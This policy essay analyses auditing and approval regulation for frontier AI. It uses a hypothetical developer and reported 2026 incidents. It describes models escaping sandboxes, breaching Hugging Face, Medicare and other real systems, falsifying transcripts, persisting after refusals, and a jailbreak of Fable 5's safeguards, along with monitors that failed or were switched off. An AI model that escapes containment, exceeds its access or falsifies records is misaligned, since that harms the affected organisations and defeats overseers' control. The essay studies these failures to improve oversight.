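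3. Report. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to Northmere and the government at the same time. A senior official at the IVO certifies that it leaves out nothing material and that the IVO has no conflict of interest.
4. Reply. If the report arrives on 1 June, Northmere has until 15 June to tell the IVO how it will carry out the recommended repairs. The IVO then has seven days to say whether those plans are adequate. Northmere must send the government a summary that includes this opinion by 1 July.
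5. Update. If the IVO determines that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. Northmere gets seven days to reply to the IVO, and the IVO another seven to give its opinion. The government must have Northmere's response within 21 days of Northmere receiving the report.

Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to reproduce an IVO's findings or after a serious incident. This is one of the bill's better provisions because it lets the government check the IVO as well as the developer.

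The procedure is much weaker once an IVO finds a problem. The bill fines a very large developer for refusing access or not replying, but not for declining to fix the problem. An IVO must refer a case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk. Where controls are inadequate but the risk is less serious, Fathom wants the government to have more ways to get companies to act early. Under approval regulation, Northmere's regulator could make a favourable opinion a condition of selling access.

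The system would also take time to start. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill authorises no money and no special hiring powers for the office that would license IVOs, while the earlier draft offered $100 million a year. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, the rules would be due by 28 August. If the office licensed the first IVO three months later, developers would have until late November 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until May 2029.

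### Should auditors be immune from lawsuits?

Under the bill, nobody could sue a licensed IVO for losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, with one exception. Victims or their representatives could sue over death or serious physical injury if they had clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct caused it. They could not sue over carelessness, or over misconduct that led only to property damage.

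An independent verification organisation (IVO) might earn a few million dollars from an assessment, so a single lawsuit over a billion-dollar catastrophe could bankrupt it, and insurers might refuse to cover it. If qualified organisations are already scarce, these risks could leave none willing to do the work. Fear of lawsuits could also lead auditors to fill their reports with caveats.

But immunity removes a strong reason for auditors to be careful. In *Liability Rules and Standards*, NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, asks whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits "as public fiduciaries", owing a duty to the public as well as to the client. The bill would protect any IVO that had a licence at the time of the assessment, however poor its work. Brundage and colleagues propose narrower legal protection, for auditors who follow established best practices. This seems better,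 because it would protect a small auditor that did its job but not one that skipped half the tests.

Fathom has argued that the power to revoke licences makes verifiers accountable for what happens in the real world. The bill requires the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified turn out to have inadequate controls, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make.

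Catastrophes are too rare for the government to judge an independent verification organization (IVO) only by whether the companies it approves cause them. Suppose an IVO wrongly approves five badly run companies, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year. The chance that none of them causes one in ten years is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The IVO would probably keep a perfect record, so the government has to inspect its work before anything goes wrong.

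### The AI Assurance Levels

Audits vary so much that a regulator learns little from knowing only that a developer has been audited. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor could conclude about Northmere | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries with safeguards on or off, written statements, some interviews | The tested system has no glaring faults | Gaps between documents and daily practice |
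| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, samples of logs, computing records, the safety case, staff in several departments | Northmere ran the tests it reported and followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Internals of every model, any system or decision, continuous monitoring | There was no undisclosed large training run | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion |
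| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Northmere kept to agreed limits, even if it was trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the best. For the companies closest to the frontier, they recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought that with investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

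AAL-1 is too weak to support an approval to sell access. An auditor at that level would largely rely on Northmere's statement that the monitor ran throughout March. At AAL-2, the auditor would sample the logs and could find the gap if the sample included the affected group. Northmere can afford an AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that one might cost $1 million or more, and $1 million is about 0.05% of Northmere's annual research spending.

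An IVO's rights under the FRONTIER Act look closer to AAL-3, because its assessment is continuous and it can demand any information it reasonably needs. But AAL-3 requires someone other than the audited company to pay the auditor, while under the Act the developer chooses and hires the IVO.

### The Frontier Model Forum's more cautious view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, wants a more limited role for outsiders. According to its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessors can confirm a developer's results, test a model with their own methods, or add expertise the company lacks. They complement internal safety work but do not replace it. Developers decide when and how deeply it is useful to involve them, and should give them only the information they need.

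Some of this caution is justified. The Forum says that few organisations can do such work rigorously and securely. It also acknowledges that documents describe how a developer intended a safeguard to work and may not show how it works under stress. It suggests repeating the most important tests, such as those with results close to a danger threshold, and reports that repeating a test often reveals subtle but important problems.

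Somebody has to decide what is "necessary", and if Northmere decides, it can keep the auditor away from the research group that switched its monitor off and still call the audit independent. The Forum was describing voluntary practice and says its report does not cover regulatory compliance, so its approach isn't meant to support an approval decision. A regulator could keep the security precautions and let the auditor, or the regulator itself, choose what to examine.

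### Auditing schemes in December 2026

Most of the auditing that governments and companies have promised has not started. Illinois' SB 315 will require yearly compliance audits from 2028, so no developer has had to pass one yet. IAPP's *A View from DC* calls the audit requirement the main difference between the Illinois law and its counterparts in California and New York.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors list SB 315 among the state laws the Act would override. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the override would take effect immediately, while the private assurance market would take years to set up. The objection is strongest for adequacy assessments, since the Act's own compliance audits would start about a year after it passed.

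In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies certify developers that volunteered, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a similar model, in which companies opt in to earn "a trusted signal" and legal clarity. A legal defence would encourage companies to take part, but would also make a certificate from a lenient verifier very valuable. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and would let people report auditors' misconduct. The Governor's November plan for independent testers still needs legislation, which suggests that neither bill has yet given California a working system.

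Donors help to fund New York's evaluation centre at Binghamton University, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it reviews. A regulator should still ask who the donors are. The centre has yet to carry out its first reviews under the RAISE Act.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor of each company's controls, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable. A signatory could hire an auditor for a narrow compliance check and claim to have kept its promise.

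In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Evaluators who are on site every week would have a good chance of noticing that a monitor was off. A regulator would need to see their contracts, particularly the terms on who can dismiss them and whether they can contact officials without permission.

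### Boeing's 737 MAX

A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that if Boeing found a structural problem in testing, it wouldn't decide alone whether the plane was ready to fly. Boeing's recent history makes this comparison less reassuring.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of its certification work to selected employees of aircraft manufacturers. These employees act on the agency's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them. Boeing employees did this work for the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

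*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) presents the findings of an investigation by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure.

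Boeing also made the software more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for certification didn't know. A similar failure could happen at Northmere if an auditor approved the model with 20 tools and the company later connected 11 more. The bill's supplemental reports would help only if the IVO learned about the change.

The comparison is limited because an IVO's staff would work for a separate organisation, and its reports would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so managers couldn't hold them back. But the FAA missed the problem despite decades of experience with aircraft, and an AI regulator would be new and might know less than either the developer or the auditor.

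In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each person who acts for it inside a manufacturer and forbade managers to interfere with their work. An AI regulator could copy both rules for embedded evaluators. It could also require auditors to send it raw test results directly, because the 10-second result might have alerted the FAA if someone had passed it on.

### Who pays, who is qualified and what the report covers

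King argues that competition will keep IVOs honest because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. Developers probably do want to avoid such IVOs, but they may also want one that is easy to satisfy. The market has only about five customers, so an IVO might have just two clients and could lose half its income by giving one of them a bad report. The FRONTIER Act's conflict-of-interest rules don't remove that pressure.

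The simplest remedy is for the regulator to choose the auditor and pay it from a fee on all developers. Northmere would still pay part of the cost but couldn't dismiss an auditor it disliked. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies. They also want an "auditor of auditors", like the board that has inspected the accountants of US public companies since the scandals of the early 2000s.

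The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that would have to pay for accidents has a good reason to inspect Northmere properly. The incentive is weaker for the worst harms, because policies have limits. If an insurer's maximum payment were $500 million, it would bear only 0.5% of the cost of a $100 billion disaster. Insurers would also have almost no past accidents to help them set prices.

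None of these remedies creates more experts, and some make the shortage worse. An engineer may not want to join an auditor if a waiting period would later keep her from better-paid jobs at AI companies. The bill lets IVOs subcontract specialised work, such as biology or computer security, as long as they remain responsible for all of it. This makes better use of the available experts, but five developers might all rely on the same few biologists. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and whether they were independent.

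A regulator can deal with narrow scope more easily. It can write the list of questions itself and require the auditor to state, for each of Northmere's claims, what it tested and what it accepted on trust. The result might look like this:

| Northmere's claim | What the auditor did | What the regulator should do |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor flags at least 95% of planted commands | Ran 700 new commands and supplied the raw results | Repeat a sample, then rely on the finding |
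| Only the 120 named engineers use the model | Compared login records with server logs for two of the six months | Ask for the other four months |
| Hired specialists failed to copy the weights | Read a summary that Northmere wrote | Get the specialists' original report |
| Staff can stop every copy within five minutes | Accepted a manager's statement | Order an unannounced drill |

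## Control failures of 2026 and the evidence that would have shown them

A manager may sincerely believe that staff can stop every copy of a model and still be wrong. In four incidents in 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic relied on a control measure that failed. In each case, evidence that could have exposed the weakness was easy to collect or already in the company's records.

### The model that kept trying

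OpenAI built a research model to work on hard problems for very long periods without help. It ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach, and OpenAI's controls checked the model's actions one at a time. This arrangement looked safe because the company's evaluations had not revealed the behaviour that followed, and earlier models had stopped when the sandbox blocked them.

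In one case that OpenAI describes, the new model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. After trying for about an hour, the model got past the sandbox and published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Staff quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it and used its ideas. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions through a series of steps that could each look acceptable.

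OpenAI noticed the failures because it had limited the model's internal use and was monitoring it. Its account doesn't date them, so an outsider can't tell how long they went on before anyone saw them.

The earlier models' record was weak evidence that the sandbox was secure, because it showed only that those models gave up. A better test would give the new model a task it can't finish without leaving the sandbox, let it run for as long as it would in real use, and record every outgoing connection. Testers would need only query access and the network records.

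### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do, so preventing harm depended heavily on containment. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company had tested and validated the sandbox. But the agents could use a shared service that was connected to the internet. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

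Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, which it connected to the breach the next day.

OpenAI had received several earlier warnings, which OpenAI lists in its technical report:

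- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and saw agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the evaluation and advised that the run didn't have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the shared service. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it.
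- On 7 July, the evaluations restarted. Agents were back on the internet early the next day.

The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, so the two groups knew about different warning signs of the same problem.

The restart is the decision an assessor should study most closely. OpenAI had evidence that it had closed the known routes, but it needed to know whether any route remained. Its records show three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July, which were less reassuring than they could have looked. Even if they had been a random sample, three failures in a row would rule out only success rates above about 63%.

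An assessor could have exposed the weakness at any time after 26 May by comparing the shared service's list of outgoing connections with the approved addresses. A record of the share of runs that OpenAI monitored could also have exposed it earlier. The company already had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company has since improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

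The third record is the evaluation's table of results. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A persistent agent has the strongest reason to look for a way around the rules when it can't succeed within them, so a list of tasks that no model has ever solved can help identify where to monitor agents.

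### What METR could check

OpenAI invited two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. Three researchers spent six days at the company over three visits and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

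In explaining the breach, OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR's independent review concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not remove the agents' main reason for attacking.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records, but an assessor should still prefer logs from a system the model cannot write to.

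The investigation doesn't answer most of the questions about control measures. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It therefore didn't cover the late-May warning or the slow response after 13 July. METR didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication and didn't verify its claims.

OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR states that no redaction affected its conclusions except where noted in its report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits. It says that it did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for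 the kind of access that US air-crash investigators get. A regulator with legal powers could set the dates itself and include the company's response.

### Anthropic's misunderstanding with a test partner

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

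The runs took place in or through an environment belonging to the security company Irregular. Anthropic believed the environment had no internet connection and told the models so in its instructions, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic cites no check that supported its belief, and acknowledges that carefully validating the connections beforehand would have helped reveal the problem.

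The false instruction also weakened a second protection, the models' training to avoid harm. One model reasoned that its action would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. In the most serious incident, another model reached several hundred rows of a company's data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. The newest of the three models stopped when it realised that it was acting on a real system, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases.

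The earliest incident dates from April, but nobody noticed until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

A random sample of 299 transcripts would almost certainly have missed the problem. Only about 1 run in 23,500 led to a breach, so the sample would have had about a 1.3% chance of including one. An assessor would have had to read about 55,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of finding one. But trying to open a public web page from one of the misconfigured machines would have exposed the fault within a minute.

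Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. A regulator should hold Northmere responsible in the same way. If a contractor runs Northmere's tests, Northmere should still have to prove that the contractor's machines are isolated, and the contract should name the person who checks this.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent got into a web portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal evaluation. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from another agency. It then retrieved public and non-public data from the portal and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said its review found no evidence that the agent had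 accessed personal information.

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the company seems to have relied largely on the agent to stop when a site refused its request. The press accounts contain no mention of a test that supported this reliance. OpenAI could have built a copy of a public website, set it to refuse some requests, and checked whether the agent stopped. It could also have had a monitor flag any agent that kept looking for restricted data after a refusal. OpenAI could then have stepped in after the failed attempt at the first agency, before the breach.

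TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI found the incident on 11 August during a retrospective search of billions of runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the company attributed the delay after discovery to validating and investigating the facts.

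The warning went to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws, where government staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute. Northmere's file should therefore include named contacts for serious incidents and the result of a practice notification, including how long it took for someone with authority to reply.

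Australia's rapid review of the incident has so far revealed little about which control failed. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but did not release the report or its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The recommendations include considering compulsory incident reporting and a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review does not itself create a reporting duty. The government is also considering duties to maintain safety controls throughout development and to allow independent assessment of models, according to UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ*, citing The Guardian.

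### Gaps that appear more than once

| Gap | Where it appeared | How an assessor could find it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An environment that the developer assumed was isolated | Long-running model, Hugging Face, Anthropic | Try to reach an outside server from inside, and repeat after every change | The test machines |
| Work that live monitoring missed | Clearest in Hugging Face and Anthropic, probable in Medicare | Compare the list of runs with the list of monitored runs | Logs |
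| Responsibility split with a contractor | Anthropic | Ask each company separately who blocks the internet connection | Contracts and interviews |
| Warnings that led to no adequate response | Hugging Face | Follow a sample of alerts to the decision that closed each one | Alert records |
| Slow detection | Hugging Face, Anthropic, Medicare | Plant harmless faults and time the response | Live systems |

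Only one case shows the contractor problem, so it is too early to call it a pattern. There is much stronger evidence for a pattern of wrongly assuming that environments were isolated. Three environments failed for different reasons, and in each case the developer had tested the boundary too weakly or had not checked it.

An assessor could look for all five gaps without the model's weights or activations. Access to these might have given an earlier warning that a model was inclined to break out. However, OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment had increased during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. It found this by reviewing the model's written reasoning and actions, which a developer can share without sharing the model.

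### Time to detection as evidence

| Incident | Breach began | Developer noticed | Delay | Developer told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days | 20 July |
| Anthropic's earliest | April | 24 July | At least 12 weeks | 27 July, though it had yet to reach one of the three |
| Medicare | 18 June | 11 August | 54 days | 10 September |

A regulator can use the time to detection to estimate how much damage a failure could do before anyone responds. At March's average rate, Northmere-4 would issue about 2.1 million commands in 54 days. A promise to stop the model within five minutes offers little protection if the company takes weeks to detect the failure.

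The starting point for measuring a delay has to be clear, because a developer that chooses its own will tend to choose a later one. The Hugging Face delay was 8 days counted from the breach, but 54 days counted from 26 May, when OpenAI's agents first used the shared service to reach the internet without permission.

These figures also leave out every incident that nobody has found. If Northmere reports an average detection time of two hours, it may have fast monitoring, or it may detect only the obvious failures. A company that searches old logs will report longer delays than one that doesn't. Northmere should report separately what its live monitoring caught and what later searches found. If faults are planted deliberately, the regulator can also count how many of them go undetected.

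### What the companies changed, and their evidence for resuming

OpenAI's most direct evidence for resuming access was for the long-running model. After pausing access and writing new evaluations, OpenAI built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than the earlier ones had, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity.

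This was a sensible test, but the published result omits the number of replays and the catch rate. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model doesn't always repeat its behaviour in a replay. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. An assessor should grade such a miss by what the command would have done if it had worked.

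OpenAI added on 20 July that it had observed no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. That same day, its staff linked the Hugging Face breach to agents in the cyber evaluations. OpenAI's statement concerned the long-running model and may be true, but OpenAI didn't say what share of the model's work it had monitored.

After the breach, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It began requiring monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give them tools. It tightened network isolation and began writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart.

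OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The company said it would first run smaller-scale training and evaluations, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behave as intended. These are the right subjects, but OpenAI set no pass mark for any of them in its August post on the breach. Waiting two weeks also doesn't show that the safeguards work. A regulator should require a developer to state in writing at the start of a pause which results would end it.

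OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software that surround its public product. This is encouraging for customers, but it doesn't show that OpenAI can safely restart evaluations without those protections. The safety of those evaluations depends on containment and monitoring.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September 2026. A useful safety case for the training run on hold would include the claim that no agent can reach an unapproved outside system during training. The evidence would include the results of escape attempts by skilled testers, complete records of outgoing connections and the share of runs monitored.

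Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), also reports a temporary halt in training, stronger security protocols and organisational changes. Anthropic promised to expand continuous monitoring of transcripts, check its vendors more rigorously and work towards an independent review by METR. These promises are not evidence that it is safe to restart, so in the same position Northmere should submit the results of attempted connections from every test machine, including its contractors'.

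### Whether disclosed incidents show poor controls

The companies that disclosed these incidents may not have the worst controls. OpenAI and Anthropic searched enormous numbers of old runs and reported what they found, while a developer that never searched would have nothing to report. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

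*What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, cautions that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. Later corrections to the companies' accounts aren't necessarily a bad sign. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that dated changes preserve a record of what the companies knew at each stage, and that silent changes would have been the real failure.

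This is a good argument against ranking developers by the number of incidents they disclose, but a weaker defence of the reporting system, which depended partly on luck. Hugging Face found its intruder before OpenAI did, and Anthropic began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure. Without that disclosure, the three organisations might still not know that a model had broken into their systems.

A regulator that punished every disclosure would reward developers for not looking for incidents. It could instead treat an incident more leniently if the developer found and reported it promptly, and give no credit for an empty incident register unless the developer had searched its logs. To test Northmere's search, the regulator could hide ten invented incidents in a copy of last year's logs and count how many the company finds.

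## Granting, limiting and withdrawing approval

Once the regulator has checked Northmere's claims, its records and its search for past incidents, it can approve the application, approve it with limits, ask for more evidence or refuse. Asking for more evidence makes sense when the evidence has a gap, for example when nobody tested a certain kind of sabotage. Refusing makes sense when the results are bad, for example when a monitor misses too many harmful commands. If the regulator only ever asks for more evidence, a company that has failed a test may never find out that it failed.

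### How sure the regulator has to be

No evidence will make the regulator certain, so it has to decide how much doubt to accept. Let *p* be the chance that Northmere's control measures are inadequate. Let *A* be the average cost of approving the application if they are inadequate, and *R* the cost of refusing it if they are adequate. Approving then has an expected cost of *pA*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*R*. Approving is the cheaper choice when

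*p* < *R* ÷ (*A* + *R*)

Suppose a six-month delay would cost $50 million in lost research, and approving a badly controlled model would cost $950 million on average. The regulator should approve the model only if it thinks the chance of inadequate controls is below 5%. Suppose also that banning the riskiest tools would cut the $950 million to $150 million and hardly affect the research. The threshold would then rise to 25%, so the regulator could accept weaker evidence for an approval limited by that ban.

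The same figures show when it is worth waiting for more evidence. If the regulator puts *p* at 10%, approving costs $95 million on average and refusing costs $45 million, while a one-month delay costs about $8 million. A month of testing would therefore be better than refusing outright, even if the testing gave the wrong answer one time in five.

These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate the real ones with much confidence. They mainly show which way a fact should shift the decision. For example, irreversible harm raises *A*, and a safer rival product that does the same job lowers *R*.

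Officials also have their own reasons to get the threshold wrong. Fear of blame can make them too strict, because everyone will know who approved a model that causes a disaster, but nobody can name the people a rejected safe model would have helped. A rich and impatient applicant pushes them to be too lenient. Both pressures are easier to spot if officials write down their estimates of *A* and *R* before they see the test results.

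### Northmere's application for internal use

In December 2026, Northmere asks for approval to let 120 engineers use Northmere-4.2 from January to June. It has no operating record for this model, so its evidence comes from tests and from three months in which staff practised the new rules with Northmere-3.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Finding | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 120 named engineers use the model | Login records from the practice period | Passes for now | Send login records and server logs every month |
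| The monitor flags at least 95% of planted harmful commands | 480 of 500, when the claim needed 484 | Fails with all 31 tools | Use 20 tools only; outside testers try 200 more commands by 15 March |
| No data leaves or enters the isolated network | Testers failed to get out from any of its 14 components | Passes for single failures | Repeat the quick tests after every change to the network |
| Specialists fail to copy the weights in 30 days | The specialists' original report | Passes against ordinary insiders | Report any new copy of the weights |
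| Staff stop every copy within five minutes | Six drills out of six with Northmere-3, one of them ordered by the regulator | Passes as written | Hold a drill every month at an hour the regulator picks |

The regulator could refuse approval because of the monitor's 20 misses, but 14 of them involved 11 of the model's tools, including one that installs outside software. The monitor missed only six of the 350 commands that used only the other 20 tools, which would support a catch rate above 96% for such commands.

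However, Northmere picked those 20 tools after seeing the results, and almost any monitor looks good if you leave out its worst results. The regulator therefore writes 200 new commands for the 20 tools. Four misses or fewer would support the 95% claim, and the monitor misses three.

The regulator approves internal use until 30 June with those tools. It can't verify the top claim, that the measures together keep the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low. It accepts the claim for this use because the users are few and known, the riskiest tools are off, and staff can stop the model quickly. It records this reasoning in the decision so that later officials can tell which new facts would undermine it.

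### Northmere's application to sell access

Six months later Northmere applies to sell access, and the evidence about its monitor is worse. In March, outside testers found that the monitor caught only 188 of 200 commands, and engineers switched it off for one research group. In April a team connected the tool that installs software, although the approval had forbidden connecting it. On 8 June the monitor scored 93%, and two days later management lowered the required score to 90%.

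The evidence supports the other sub-claims. Only two of 200 testers with false identities got access to the strongest computer-security functions, which is the maximum the claim allows. But these results can't make up for the monitor's shortcomings, because Northmere's argument relies on the monitor to catch a model that acts harmfully on its own, which an identity check can't do.

The regulator considers letting Northmere sell to 50 vetted firms without the software-installing tool. That would be reasonable if the 93% were the only problem. But a limit works only if the company keeps to it, and Northmere broke one in April. The regulator refuses, and tells Northmere what a new application must contain:

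- The monitor flags at least 484 of 500 new commands that the regulator has chosen.
- For 90 days, the monitor's count of commands matches the servers' own count.
- Northmere changes no pass mark without the regulator's agreement.

The regulator renews approval for internal use for 90 days and requires Northmere to send both counts every night. It could fairly have ended internal use as well, but renewal is defensible because the regulator can now learn within a day that a monitor has been switched off, rather than months later.

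### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from offering two models to foreign nationals, then allowed both again within three weeks. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) calls this the government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations. The episode is also the best real example of officials withdrawing and restoring permission based on evidence from outside the model.

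On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in hacking, while Mythos 5 has fewer. Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

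On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A regulator should find out whether a company can carry out a limit before imposing it.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government cleared the version with fewer safeguards first, presumably because it was relying on who the users were. This limited approval was insecure, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department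 greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

### What satisfied the government

Anthropic's public case for Fable 5 consisted of a comparison with weaker models, a new classifier, a verdict from government testers, and a set of promises.

Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most informative evidence. Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. If so, Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get. But the comparison covers only those examples, so it doesn't show that the technique would fail on harder targets that weaker models can't handle.

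The two sides disagree on this point. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no abilities unique to that model. The report on the workaround might settle the matter, but the public has seen only secondhand descriptions of it, and Amazon says it doesn't share the details of such discussions with governments.

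Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much it varied them. It acknowledges that the classifier also flags more harmless coding requests, but doesn't say how many more. Even a more exact block rate would cover only one known technique, and at 99%, someone who keeps trying could still get through.

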